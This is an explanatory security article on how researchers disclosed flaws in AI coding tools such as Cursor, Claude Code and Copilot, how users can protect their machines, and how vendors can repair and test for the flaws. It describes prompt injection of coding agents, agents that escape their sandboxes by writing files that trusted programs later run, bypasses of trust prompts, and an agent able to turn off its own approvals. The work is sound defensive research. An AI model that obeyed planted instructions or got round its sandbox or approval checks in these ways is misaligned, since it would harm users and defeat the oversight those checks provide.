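Publishing on 29 January would have been hard to justify, because Cursor had only just received the details through its official channel and Mindgard had little reason yet to expect silence. CERT/CC would not have published then either, since nobody had involved it. If Mindgard had involved CERT/CC on 3 March, when it sent the second of those requests, CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 17 April, 88 days before Mindgard published.

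By 15 March the case for publishing was much stronger. A generous finder might have restarted the 90-day period on 20 January because of the failed invitation, which would have moved its end to 20 April. Mindgard seems to have gained little by waiting longer than that.

The actual fix came in August, between 18 and 48 days after publication. Suppose Cursor had reacted just as quickly to an earlier publication:

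| Publication | Days private | Days public without a fix | Fix available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 45 | 18 to 48 | 16 February to 18 March |
| 15 March | 90 | 18 to 48 | 2 April to 2 May |
| 14 July | 211 | 18 to 48 | August |

On this assumption, publishing in March would have left users exposed to a publicly known flaw for no longer than they were in the summer. It would also have spared them 121 days in which someone else who found the flaw could have used it while they were unaware of it.

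If Cursor was about to fix the flaw privately, publishing in March would have exposed users to a publicly known flaw for no good reason. Nobody outside Cursor could know whether a fix was coming, which is why unanswered messages matter so much. A vendor that says "we expect to ship this in April" gives the finder a reason to wait.

Mindgard would have lost nothing by setting a deadline in its first email, and a deadline might have made it unnecessary to publish without a fix. From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9% of Project Zero's 1,927 reports within 90 days or the 14-day grace period. Project Zero also says that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures about its own policy, with no comparison group, and a vendor may take a deadline from Google more seriously than one from a small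 security firm. But even if Cursor had ignored the deadline, Mindgard would have had a date set in advance for acting.

If a vendor says that it won't fix something, Project Zero also stops treating the report as a vulnerability and publishes it as an ordinary bug. Cursor said in July that the git.exe report was out of scope. If it had decided this and told Mindgard by February, Mindgard could have followed the same rule and published months earlier, and Cursor would have had little reason to complain.

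### Does publicity make vendors faster?

The main study of this question dates from 2006. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws with and without public disclosure. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure, with no private period first, brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded faster when CERT/CC handled the case.

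These results depend on how well the researchers adjusted for possible differences between the flaws that finders publish and those they report privately. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 as survival curves, which show the share of flaws that remain unpatched over time. The raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. That doesn't refute the study, because a raw comparison mixes the effect of publicity with any such differences between the flaws.

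The result is also about vendors of twenty years ago, most of whom had no automatic updates or bounty programmes, so I trust its direction more than its size.

 

Cursor's behaviour is consistent with that. It left the flaw open for 211 days, replied publicly one day after Mindgard published, and shipped a fix within seven weeks. The timing could be a coincidence. If a fix had an even chance of arriving in any 211-day period without publicity, it would have had about a 15% chance of arriving in the 48 days after publication. So publication probably helped, but one case isn't enough to be sure, and Cursor has not said when it started work on the fix. Cursor also fixed Manifold's worktree finding within three days of a private report, so it did not always need public pressure.

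### What attackers gain

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports typically describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw to use instead. But the team adds that attackers who do reuse published bugs prefer design and logic flaws that need little further work. The git.exe flaw is one of these, because a description of it is enough to exploit it. Project Zero's argument therefore doesn't apply to it, or to most of the other flaws that run a repository's code when a tool opens a folder.

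A study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute gives a further reason for caution. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, the study found that criminals got a critical head start when exploit code came out before a patch, and that early exploit code did not make companies feel more urgency about fixing the problem. The second finding seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, but the study looked at corporate networks, so it probably measured how fast customers install patches rather than how fast vendors write them. Since all 473 flaws had been exploited, the study can't show how often publication leads to an attack.

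By July, though, keeping the git.exe flaw secret protected users less than it had in the winter. Kalendarov and colleagues had published their binary-planting research on 4 June, day 171, according to The Hacker News, and any reader could have tried a planted git.exe in Cursor's editor the same day. Mindgard's article made the attack easier to notice, but withholding the details for the last 40 days had kept little from a competent attacker.

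Publication also helps defenders only if they hear about it. Most of Cursor's seven million users probably never read a security blog or an advisory. But an administrator who reads one can protect every machine in a company, and journalists and security products pass the warning on, so publication can help people who never read it. Freelancers and students, who have no administrator, may benefit very little.

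### An hour's notice: the VS Code token flaw

On 2 June 2026, the researcher Ammar Askar published a flaw in the browser version of VS Code with almost no warning. One click on a link could let an attacker steal the victim's GitHub token, which gives access to private repositories. Askar's post, *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug*, included a working demonstration. Its timeline begins with a message to an old contact in GitHub's security team an hour before publication. SecurityWeek noted that Microsoft, which owns GitHub and makes VS Code, had received no formal notice.

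The next day, Microsoft added a confirmation step as a stopgap and merged a more complete fix. Users were exposed to a public flaw for about a day, compared with at least 18 days for the git.exe flaw. Part of the difference is that Microsoft can change a web editor on its own servers, whereas Cursor's users have to receive a new version of a desktop program. But the case also shows that a vendor can act quickly once it accepts that a flaw is urgent.

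Askar's reasons differed from Mindgard's. In April 2023, Askar had privately reported another VS Code flaw. Microsoft fixed it after 51 days but rated it moderate and refused a bounty. Askar promised to publish any later VS Code flaws. The 2026 post apologised to the VS Code team, who would have liked more time, and described publication as one of the few ways to influence Microsoft's security response centre.

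That is a weaker justification than Mindgard's, because Mindgard had evidence that the vendor was not dealing with the flaw it published, while Askar's grievance was about how Microsoft had treated earlier ones. Microsoft's quick fix suggests that a week's private notice would have been enough, and Askar could have published on the eighth day whatever Microsoft did. But researchers who do unpaid work and then see their findings dismissed may stop reporting flaws, and a week's notice would not have solved that problem.

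### Publishing a warning without details

Project Zero began announcing its reports in July 2025. Within about a week of contacting a vendor, the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The main aim was to help companies that build on someone else's software, such as phone makers that use another firm's chips, ask for the fix and prepare to ship it. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the idea.

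An announcement like this would have suited the git.exe flaw in one respect, because the line "Cursor, reported 15 December, deadline 15 March" would have given attackers almost no help, but customers could have asked Cursor about it. Cursor's CISO might then have looked for the report well before July.

The warning could have told users how to protect themselves only by saying that the danger came from opening unfamiliar folders on Windows, which would have been enough for many attackers to guess the rest. A finder can often give useful advice about a complicated flaw without revealing its cause, but a flaw this simple forces a choice between a warning that is safe to publish and one that users can act on. It would be sensible to announce only the product and deadline at first, then publish the details and advice together if the deadline passes.

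### One weakness, many vendors

Choosing a publication date is harder when several vendors' tools share a flaw, because the vendors fix it at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest vendor leaves users of every tool unaware of the flaw until then, but publishing when the first fix is ready leaves users of the other tools with a publicly known flaw and no fix.

Manifold Security published its GitSpawn findings for all seven agents at once, although four of the eight findings had no fix. The Hacker News reports that Manifold described only five of the eight in detail, and that it had seen the pattern in more agents than it named. Withholding some details probably did little to protect the unnamed agents, because all the findings used the same Git setting and anyone could test other tools for it.

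Waiting would not have preserved much secrecy either, because other researchers had already found or described the same weakness. Some of the fixes also revealed it. The code for goose, one of the repaired agents, is developed in public, and Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labeled as a security change. An attacker who read the goose patch would have learned what to try against Qwen Code or Grok Build.

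The binary-planting reports raise the same problem with less cooperative vendors. Two of the vendors had rejected the reports and didn't think they had anything to release, so no amount of waiting would have produced a shared release date with them.

Existing guidance discusses such cases but doesn't settle them. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers cases with several parties separately from those with one finder and one vendor, with sections on multiple finders and complicated supply chains. Anthropic says that when a pattern affects many projects, it aims to notify everyone and give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes. It doesn't say what happens if one maintainer never responds. Its general rule is to call in a coordinator after 15 days of silence and publish when the deadline expires. Applying that rule here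 would be reasonable, because all the vendors would get the same date and the slowest could not delay publication.

A serious drawback of a common date for coding tools is that the finder may not know all the vendors. New agents appear often, and many call Git in similar ways. A coordinator can contact more vendors than one security firm, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Project Zero cites leaks and slower patches as reasons for not sharing its reports beyond the vendor responsible for the fix.

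### When there may never be a complete fix

Finders set deadlines on the assumption that the vendor can finish the repair, but nobody knows how to completely stop models from following planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A finder who waits for a complete fix may never publish. It is also unclear whether many vendors will accept reports of prompt injection, or what patching a model would mean.

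When setting a disclosure deadline, it helps to separate the model's weakness from the product behavior that makes it dangerous. Amazon could not fix the tendency of Kiro's model to follow planted instructions, but it could restrict what the agent wrote without approval, so an ordinary deadline makes sense for that fix. An ordinary deadline also makes sense for fixing Copilot's ability to turn off its own approvals.

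The exact wording of a successful injection deserves more caution because much of an attack's success depends on it, as Liu and colleagues found. A finder can give the vendor the full text privately and publish only the steps that follow from it. Determined attackers will find their own wording by trial and error, but leaving it out of the article doesn't hurt defenders, who need to know which action to block.

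Current policies cover this situation only indirectly. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system, and Anthropic negotiates a date when a specification has to change. No single vendor can solve prompt injection quickly either, but an extension is useful only if a solution is coming. Project Zero's new policy fits better, although Silvanovich doesn't mention prompt injection. The team publishes on a fixed date and describes how users are protected, without first having to agree with the vendor that the flaw is fixed. If a vendor has made an attack less likely but not impossible, the team could describe that partial defence accurately.

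Vendors may also reject such a report as out of scope on the day it arrives. Under Project Zero's rule for bugs that a vendor won't fix, the finder could then publish at once. This is fair to the vendor but can be dangerous for users if the triager has made a mistake, as may happen with a quick decision. The programme that received Mindgard's report, for example, closed and reopened it on the same day. A finder should therefore challenge a rejection once, with a date for the answer, before treating it as permission to publish.

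## Protecting developer machines while the flaw is open

After Mindgard published the git.exe flaw on 14 July 2026, anyone could read how to exploit it, but Cursor's users had no confirmed fix until August. Cursor's security page and changelog still did not name the flaw on 15 July, according to Gridinsoft's *Cursor git.exe Flaw*. One customer wrote on Cursor's forum that their security team had paused use of the editor. Removing the tool is the surest protection, and Kalendarov and colleagues recommend it for agents that vendors have declined to fix. Teams that need to keep the tool have weaker options, and isolation is the most effective of them.

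### Opening the repository on a disposable machine

If a developer opens a stranger's repository in a virtual machine, any code the repository runs can normally reach only what is inside that machine and on its network. This limit applies however the code came to run, including in ways nobody has found yet. Mindgard recommends a virtual machine or Windows Sandbox, a feature of the professional editions of Windows that discards everything when the user closes it.

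How well a virtual machine protects a developer depends on what the developer puts in it. If it holds their SSH keys or can access their home folder, it gives an attacker most of what they want. An agent needs a login to its vendor's service, so the machine can't be entirely free of credentials, but using a separate account with a low spending limit keeps the loss small if the login is stolen. The machine should also have no route to the company's internal network.

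Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the core of the host's operating system, but they are easier to get wrong. If a developer opens a folder in Cursor on Windows and only then moves the project into a container, Cursor has already run the planted git.exe at start-up. According to VS Code's documentation, the editor automatically trusts some containers and GitHub's cloud workspaces, so restricted mode adds no second layer of protection there.

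An attack can also get out of a sandbox through the files an agent writes. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that agents in Docker's sandboxes work by default on the real project folder, so their changes appear on the developer's machine at once. An agent could add a Git hook that runs on that machine at the next commit. The developer wouldn't see it in `git diff`, which leaves out the folder where Git keeps hooks. Docker advises treating files from such a session like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor.

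### Blocking programs in project folders

AppLocker and App Control are Windows features that let administrators decide which programs may run. Mindgard suggests using them to block git.exe in the folders where developers keep repositories. The real Git is normally installed elsewhere, so it keeps working. The rule applies no matter which process tries to start the file, so it also covers other tools with the same weakness.

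The AppLocker rule has to identify the file by its path. A hash rule matches a fingerprint of a program's contents, and an attacker can change that fingerprint by altering a single byte. Mindgard's sample path begins with %USERPROFILE%, the Windows shorthand for a user's own folder. AppLocker has its own shorthands and doesn't accept this one, so an administrator has to write out the path with a wildcard for the user's name. The administrator can then test the rule by trying to run a renamed copy of Calculator from a test repository.

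Deciding how much to block is harder. A rule for git.exe alone doesn't stop programs with other names. Cyber Security News reports that Cursor also tried to run hatch.exe, named after a Python project tool, when a repository contained an ordinary Python settings file. Blocking every program in project folders would stop these too, but it would also block the programs that developers compile and run there. A reasonable compromise is to block all programs in one folder set aside for unfamiliar repositories, and to block only a list of known names everywhere else. Administrators can first run the rule in audit mode, which logs what it would have blocked.

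These rules do little against malicious Git settings or task files, which can make a trusted program, such as the system shell, run the attacker's command.

### Turning on Workspace Trust

Cursor gives two reasons for leaving Workspace Trust off by default. The first is that users might confuse its restricted mode with Cursor's Privacy Mode, which concerns how the company handles their code. The second is that the protection is hard to understand, because Workspace Trust guards against malicious folders but not malicious extensions.

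Developers can turn on Workspace Trust in their settings. Companies can enforce it with a policy that overrides those settings, as Cursor's *Deployment Patterns* describes, but the policy is easy to get wrong. On Linux, it is a file in the user's home folder, and Cursor runs without policy restrictions if the file is missing or contains invalid JSON. On macOS, the sample profile that turns on Workspace Trust also turns off automatic updates, so an administrator who left that line in would delay the eventual fix.

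Trust also extends to subfolders. If a developer has trusted the folder that holds all their projects, a stranger's repository cloned into it is trusted from the start. VS Code's documentation suggests keeping unfamiliar repositories under a separate parent folder.

The main drawback of restricted mode is that it disables the agent, the reason many people use Cursor. Cursor's *Agent Security* recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories instead. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* advises companies to enforce Workspace Trust, but to use restricted mode only for truly untrusted code. Once a developer trusts a folder so they can use the agent, the protection ends, and Cursor remembers the decision. The command-line tool Claude Code generally skips its trust check when it runs without a person present, according to Anthropic, so automated jobs on unfamiliar code need isolation.

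It is also unclear whether Workspace Trust stopped Cursor from running a planted git.exe. In its July statement, Cursor said that restricted mode prevents malicious repositories from running code automatically, but it has not published a test of this case. Mindgard points out that Cursor looked for Git while loading the project, whereas Workspace Trust was designed around extensions, terminals and tasks. However, VS Code has used Workspace Trust to restrict Git since 2021, and Cursor may have inherited some of this protection.

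The closest published test of whether Workspace Trust blocks this flaw involved Trae, another AI IDE, which has the feature on by default. Cyber Security News reports that Trae kept looking for git.exe in an untrusted folder. This suggests the feature may not protect Cursor either, but Trae is a different product and may have looked for the file without running it. Anyone with Cursor 3.2.16 could check in minutes by turning on Workspace Trust and opening Mindgard's test repository without trusting it. Without such a test, a security team shouldn't rely on the feature against this flaw.

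### Inspecting a folder before opening it

Developers should inspect a folder in a file manager or plain text editor, because the AI coding tool, or even a terminal prompt that shows Git's status, could set off the attack. Windows hides common file extensions by default, so a planted git.exe appears as "git" until the user changes that setting. The main things to look for are:

- **Planted programs.** Any program at the top level is suspicious, especially one named after a common tool.
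- **Files that start things.** These include VS Code's task and settings files, MCP server definitions, and the folders that Cursor, Claude Code and Codex use for project settings.
- **Git configuration.** If the repository arrived as files rather than through a clone, Manifold Security recommends reading .git/config before running an agent. It warns that Git can run any program named in a setting there, according to Expert Insights.
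- **Nested repositories.** A bare repository, of the kind Steven described, can sit in a subfolder under any name. Its contents give it away, including files called HEAD and config.

A developer who doesn't need the project's history can delete the .git folder before opening the project, which is easier than checking whether each setting in it is safe. The developer needs to do the same for any nested repositories.

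A developer inspecting a folder can miss a malicious file, and an agent may write a malicious task file after the inspection. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend barring the agent from writing to the folders that control the editor, where the tool allows it.

### Limiting what a thief can take

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the damage from an attack, though they don't stop it. If an attacker copies a token at a random point in its life, it stays valid for another half of its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Cursor recommends short-lived tokens instead of long-lived keys for its cloud agents.

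Short-lived tokens help less if the attacker's program keeps running, or if Cursor keeps restarting it, because the program can copy each new token. A token's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime. If a token can only read one repository, an attacker can do limited harm with it, even after stealing it repeatedly. Kalendarov and colleagues advise against running coding tools from accounts with cloud administrator roles or access to production systems.

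Cursor also lets users list files that the agent may not read. This doesn't protect secrets from a planted program, which can read files without going through the agent, and Cursor warns that the list can't stop terminal commands or MCP tools from reading them either.

### What each measure stops

| Measure | Planted program | Git configuration | Files that run on opening | Configuration written by the agent | Cost |
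|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable machine without credentials | Contains it | Contains it | Contains them | Contains it, unless the files return to the real machine | Set-up time and a second set of tools |
| Path rules on Windows | Stop it in the listed folders | Miss it | Miss most | Miss most, but stop a program the agent plants | May block developers' own programs |
| Workspace Trust, with the folder left restricted | Unproven in Cursor | Stops it in VS Code; other tools vary | Stops tasks | Stops it, because the agent is off | No agent |
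| Inspection before opening | Catches it if the reader knows the name | Catches visible settings | Catches visible commands, but may miss scripts they call | Misses later changes | Time for every repository |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | More frequent logins |
| The agent's own sandbox | Misses it | Misses it if the tool itself runs Git | Misses them | Often misses it | Some legitimate commands fail |

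The measures work best together because they fail for different reasons. For a company using Cursor on Windows in July 2026, a path rule was probably the best quick step, since an administrator could apply it to every machine without removing the agent. But that rule would not have protected against GitSpawn seven weeks later.

### Why the agent's sandbox does not help

An operating system applies a sandbox to a particular process and any programs that process starts. When the sandbox is on, Cursor can run its agent's terminal commands inside it, but the editor itself starts Git directly, outside it, to find the project's root folder. The planted git.exe therefore runs with the editor's permissions, which are the user's.

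Cursor's worktree set-up step also ran outside the sandbox, even after the July update. Users can skip the step with a documented option, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) presents Pillar Security's findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, and describes a less direct way around a sandbox. In most cases, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote a file in the project folder, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded. For example, an agent could alter a project's own copy of the Python interpreter, which Cursor's Python extension then ran while looking for interpreters.

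Other findings were gaps in the rules themselves. Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, without checking what its options could make it do. Agents in three of the tools could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and can do things the agent can't. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

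Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws Pillar found in their own code, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the attacks difficult.

A sandbox can still stop an agent from reading SSH keys with a direct command, if its limits are as strict as the user believes. VS Code's experimental sandbox of February 2026 blocked network access by default, but the current guide, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, says that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound connections by default. The guide gives a command for checking the current limits. Containing a program that the editor starts requires putting the editor inside the boundary too, for example by running it in a virtual machine.

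### What monitoring can detect

Companies often run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records which program started each process. Windows has no general rule for blocking a program only when a particular process starts it, so doing this usually requires EDR or a similar product, according to Mindgard.

Exploitation of the git.exe flaw is easy to spot because Cursor.exe repeatedly starts a git.exe from a project folder. An alert for any git.exe that runs from outside the usual installation folders would catch this, and should produce few false alarms once the team has excluded applications that ship their own copy of Git. Kalendarov and colleagues suggest a broader alert for unsigned programs that run from user profiles, downloads or repositories. That would raise many false alarms on developers' machines, because the programs developers compile are usually unsigned and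 run from the same places.

GitSpawn is harder to spot because the genuine Git program starts both the attacker's command and legitimate helpers, so the team has to learn which are normal. Configuration written by an agent may not run until days later. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend an alert when an agent makes a change the user didn't ask for to a file that can start programs. Cohen and colleagues also advise customers to ask vendors whether their tools can distinguish files made by the agent from files made by the user.

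Cursor's hooks can log or block what the agent does. But they run at set points in the agent's work, so they wouldn't detect the editor starting a planted git.exe.

An alert may come too late to prevent theft, since a program can copy a token in seconds. VS Code's guide warns that stopping an agent doesn't undo commands that have finished, and that resetting its approvals doesn't revoke credentials. If a planted program has run, the security team should disconnect the machine and revoke every credential the user's account could reach. It should issue replacements from a different machine, or the program may steal them too. Reinstalling the affected machine is safer than searching it for everything an attacker may have left behind.

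Teams that keep old process records should search those too. A git.exe that Cursor started from a project folder in March 2026 could reveal an attack from before the flaw was public.

### A stranger's repository to review today

Suppose in December 2026 a reviewer has to assess an unfamiliar library by the end of the day. The reviewer's Windows laptop still has Cursor 3.2.16 because their company controls updates and has not approved a newer version.

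1. **Read the code in a web browser first.** The code host's website displays the files without running them on the laptop, and a git.exe at the top level would be visible. If the review concerns only a few files, the reviewer can finish here.
2. **Start Windows Sandbox.** The reviewer turns off the shared clipboard, shares no folders, and signs in to no company accounts. Git and a plain text editor are enough to begin with.
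3. **Clone the repository without its submodules.** Submodules are other repositories that a project includes, and a recursive clone fetches them all. The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious repository run code during such a clone. Git's developers fixed it in November, but Git for Windows had no fixed release on 10 November, so the reviewer should check the version. An ordinary clone avoids the problem.
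4. **Inspect the files.** If the reviewer finds a planted git.exe, the review is over. There is no need to find out what the program does, and the security team should hear about it because colleagues may have opened the same project.
5. **Use an agent only inside the sandbox.** If the reviewer needs one, they can install an up-to-date tool there and sign in with a separate account. The agent may still follow planted instructions, but it has little to steal.
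6. **Bring out only the written notes.** The reviewer then closes the sandbox and revokes the agent's login. Copying the project to the laptop and opening it in Cursor would undo all the earlier precautions.

If a client sends the code as an archive, the reviewer should unpack it inside the sandbox and delete the .git folder before opening the project in any tool.

The review should also cover the library's installation and build scripts. If the company adopts the library, those scripts will run on its developers' own machines, with their credentials.

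## Repairing the flaw and telling users

Isolation and path rules limit the harm from an unfixed flaw, but each user has to apply them. The vendor can usually remove the cause for everyone with a small change to the tool. The right change depends on how the repository got its code to run.

### A repair for each cause

Cursor fixed the git.exe flaw by no longer relying on Windows to find Git. Cursor wrote in August 2026 that its editor now finds the full path to Git, checks it and runs that exact file. The editor also rejects any copy of Git in the working folder or a folder above it. The folders above matter when a developer opens only part of a stranger's repository, because the stranger's git.exe may be at the top level, outside the open folder.

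A tool should find Git's full path before it reads anything from the project. Datadog Security Labs made Claude Code run a file from a repository by changing PATH through the project's settings. If a tool applies such settings before it looks for Git, it can find the full path to the wrong program. Cursor's check would still reject a fake Git inside the project, but it might accept one in another folder where the attacker had managed to put files, such as a second repository.

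Cursor's description covers only Git and "IDE operations", so it is unclear whether Cursor also repaired the search for npx.exe in its command-line agent, which Kalendarov and colleagues had reported in February. It is also unclear whether Cursor stopped the editor from trying to run hatch.exe from project folders, a flaw that Cyber Security News described in *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks*. A vendor that repairs one file name at a time can expect more reports. A more reliable fix is to send every program launch through a single function that applies the check, and to make the build fail if other code starts a program directly.

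A full path also protects only the program it names. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* describes CVE-2025-46334, a flaw in Git GUI on Windows through which the genuine program could run a file named sh.exe, or one of several common conversion programs, from the repository.

GitSpawn needs a different repair because the genuine Git runs a command named in the repository's settings. A program that calls Git can override those settings for that call. grith found a set of these overrides in Claude Code 2.1.263. They blank core.fsmonitor, which stopped the attack in grith's own test. They also make Git ignore the repository's hooks and refuse bare repositories hidden in subfolders.

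With this repair, the vendor has to know every dangerous setting and override it in every call to Git. The review feature in goose passed one override, according to The Hacker News, which only affects how Git prints unusual file names. OpenAI's three records for Codex each concern a different setting, and the signature-checking route that Nizry found in Claude Code combined two settings. A tool can reduce the problem by calling Git less often. For example, it can usually read the current branch's name from a small text file in the .git folder without starting Git.

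Since version 1.63.1, VS Code has avoided the need for a list by running no Git commands in a folder until the user trusts it. Nizry recommends the same "hard-gate" for anything that executes commands or loads potentially dangerous settings. Until they answer the prompt, users miss only some information about the state of the project.

paddo criticises Anthropic for relying on overrides instead of a gate, whereas grith thinks the overrides are the right fix. A tool really needs both. The gate protects users until they decide, even against settings that nobody has thought of. But most people who want to use an agent will accept the prompt, and from then on only the overrides stop a hidden Git setting from running a command.

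The prompt also has to be hard to bypass. The commondir flaw, which let a repository skip Claude Code's prompt, affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026). The commondir file had to point to a folder the user had already trusted, so the attacker had to know or guess that folder's path, which is feasible if many developers use the same folder names. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

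None of these repairs protects against an agent that writes a malicious task file after the user has trusted the project. That protection requires an approval step before the agent changes a file that the editor may execute. Amazon added such a step in Kiro 0.11.

The check can still fail if the list of protected files is incomplete, as Microsoft found when it had to repair Copilot a second time. It can also fail if the tool checks the name of a symbolic link against the list instead of the path of the file it points to. If the agent can also change protected files with terminal commands, the terminal needs an equivalent check.

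### How Anthropic's and Cursor's repairs failed

Anthropic has repaired Claude Code's handling of Git several times.

| Claude Code version | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.0.34 (5 November 2025) | Anthropic stopped running `git status` before the trust prompt |
| 2.0.50 | Five other Git commands still ran before the prompt |
| 2.0.71 (December 2025) | Anthropic fixed the route that Nizry had found through one of them |
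| 2.1.38 until 2.1.163 | A flaw in worktree handling let core.fsmonitor help an attack get out of the sandbox |
| 2.1.111 | Anthropic added the cloud review, which called Git without the full set of overrides |
| 2.1.193 (25 June 2026) | Manifold found that Claude Code was again running the repository's command at start-up |
| 2.1.196 | Anthropic fixed the start-up behaviour again, within three days of the report |

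The first repair was too narrow because it removed one command but left five similar ones. The start-up behaviour later came back, and Manifold confirmed it in version 2.1.193, which Anthropic released 232 days after 2.0.34. Nobody has published why it returned or in which release, so it may have been there for one version or for months. The cloud review, a new feature, never received the older code's protection.

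The worktree flaw shows that a setting can be dangerous in more than one way. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607*, a malicious repository could combine symbolic links with core.fsmonitor to overwrite files in the user's home folder, including one that the shell runs at startup. The attack also needed a prompt injection, so a check that covered only what happened before the trust prompt would have missed it.

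Cursor's worktree step was also a new feature, and it repeated the cause of CVE-2025-64109 five months after that flaw was fixed. Manifold argued that the two flaws differed only in which file carried the command. If Cursor had kept the first attack as a test, the test would have passed despite the new flaw, because it would have checked only whether a command in the old file ran.

### A test for every build

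A better test checks whether anything from the repository runs before the user has agreed, since all these flaws have that outcome. The vendor can automate the audit that researchers do by hand and run it on every build.

1. **Make a marker repository.** Put a harmless script in every place from which a tool has been known to take a command, including planted helper programs, Git settings, task files, hooks, server definitions and worktree set-up files. Each script writes its own name to a file outside the repository, so that a failure identifies the route.
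2. **Deliver it as a clone and as an unpacked archive.** A clone would leave out the malicious Git settings.
3. **Open it in the new build with default settings.** Repeat this on each operating system and for each feature that starts work in a repository. At the trust prompt, wait several minutes, press a harmless key and then refuse. Cursor ran git.exe on a timer, and Grok Build ran its command on the first keystroke.
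4. **Check that no script has run.** A single name in the output file should block the release. If the tool shows no trust prompt, the expected result is the same.
5. **Check the trap.** Run a plain `git status` in the archive copy and confirm that the core.fsmonitor script fires. If it doesn't, an empty output file proves nothing.

Suppose a tool has six ways to start work in a repository and runs on three operating systems. With two forms of delivery, testing every combination takes 36 runs. At five minutes each, the runs take three hours in sequence, or about five minutes in parallel on 36 virtual machines. Even a company that releases a version every day or two has time for this.

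The scripts can catch only routes that somebody has thought of, so the test should also save the list of processes from each run and compare it with the previous build's. If a new Git command appears before the trust prompt, a developer has to justify it, even if no script ran. A rule against unexplained Git calls would have flagged the five commands in Claude Code 2.0.50 without anyone having to work out how to exploit them.

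The vendor can test an agent's file writing without involving the model, whose behaviour varies between runs. The test calls the file-writing tool directly to change a task file and checks that this triggers an approval request. The vendor then repeats the test through a symbolic link and through the terminal.

Here is what the test would have needed to catch some of the past flaws:

| Flaw | What the test needs |
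|---|---|
| Cursor's git.exe | A Windows run with default settings |
| Claude Code running Git at start-up again | The archive copy, left at the trust prompt |
| Claude Code's cloud review | A run that starts a review |
| Cursor's worktree step | A run that starts the agent with the worktree option |
| Claude Code's forged trust decision | A second folder, already trusted, for the repository to point to |
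| Kiro's task file | A direct call to the writing tool |

Half of these depend on someone adding a run for a particular feature or situation. The vendor could require such a run before releasing any new feature that touches a repository.

A test also protects a repair from well-meant changes. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a Cursor user reported an approval step as a bug. If a developer removed such a step to satisfy users, the test would fail, and the team would have to decide whether the convenience was worth the security risk.

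### What Cursor's customers heard after 14 July

Cursor did not clearly tell customers until August that it had repaired the git.exe flaw. Before then, customers had to rely on conflicting press reports.

The day after Mindgard published, *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (It's FOSS) reported that a spokesperson had told the news outlet Dark Reading "we are addressing this". Cyber Security News later wrote that Cursor had told reporters it addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. On 28 July, *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also reported that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard's article.

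Cursor may not actually have had a fix by 13 July. The spokesperson's words suggest that it was still working on one. Cursor also didn't mention a fix in its own July statement, although that would have been its best answer to Mindgard.

The main evidence for an early fix comes from a customer who started the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*. Their company tested a recent build and found that a planted git.exe no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off. The customer didn't name the version, so the test shows only that some repair was probably in place before Cursor confirmed it.

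The customer's security team had paused use of Cursor and needed a statement from the vendor before allowing it again, because press coverage isn't enough for most security reviews. Cursor first replied with a link to its July statement, which recommended Workspace Trust. The customer then asked whether Cursor had changed the way it looks for Git or whether Workspace Trust was the only protection. The answer determines whether administrators have to roll out an update or enforce the Workspace Trust setting.

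Cursor eventually confirmed in the thread that the search itself had changed, and updated its statement to recommend version 3.13.25 or later. It called the customer's complaint about communication fair and promised to work on it. The customer had also asked where Cursor would announce such fixes, but Cursor didn't name a place in its reply.

If the July date is right, Cursor fixed the flaw before the details were published, then let customers believe for weeks that it was still unfixed. If the date is wrong, some customers read that they were safe when they weren't. Cursor could have prevented either problem by publishing one sentence that gave the version number of the fix.

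### A CVE record without the vendor

A finder can get a CVE record even if the vendor does nothing. The GitSpawn flaw in Hermes Agent, for example, has a CVE number although Manifold got no triage after six contacts through five channels. Each numbering authority (CNA) covers certain products, and a vendor that is a CNA normally handles its own products. For other products, the finder can ask a CNA with a wider scope, such as VulnCheck, or MITRE as a last resort. The vendor can dispute the record but can't veto it.

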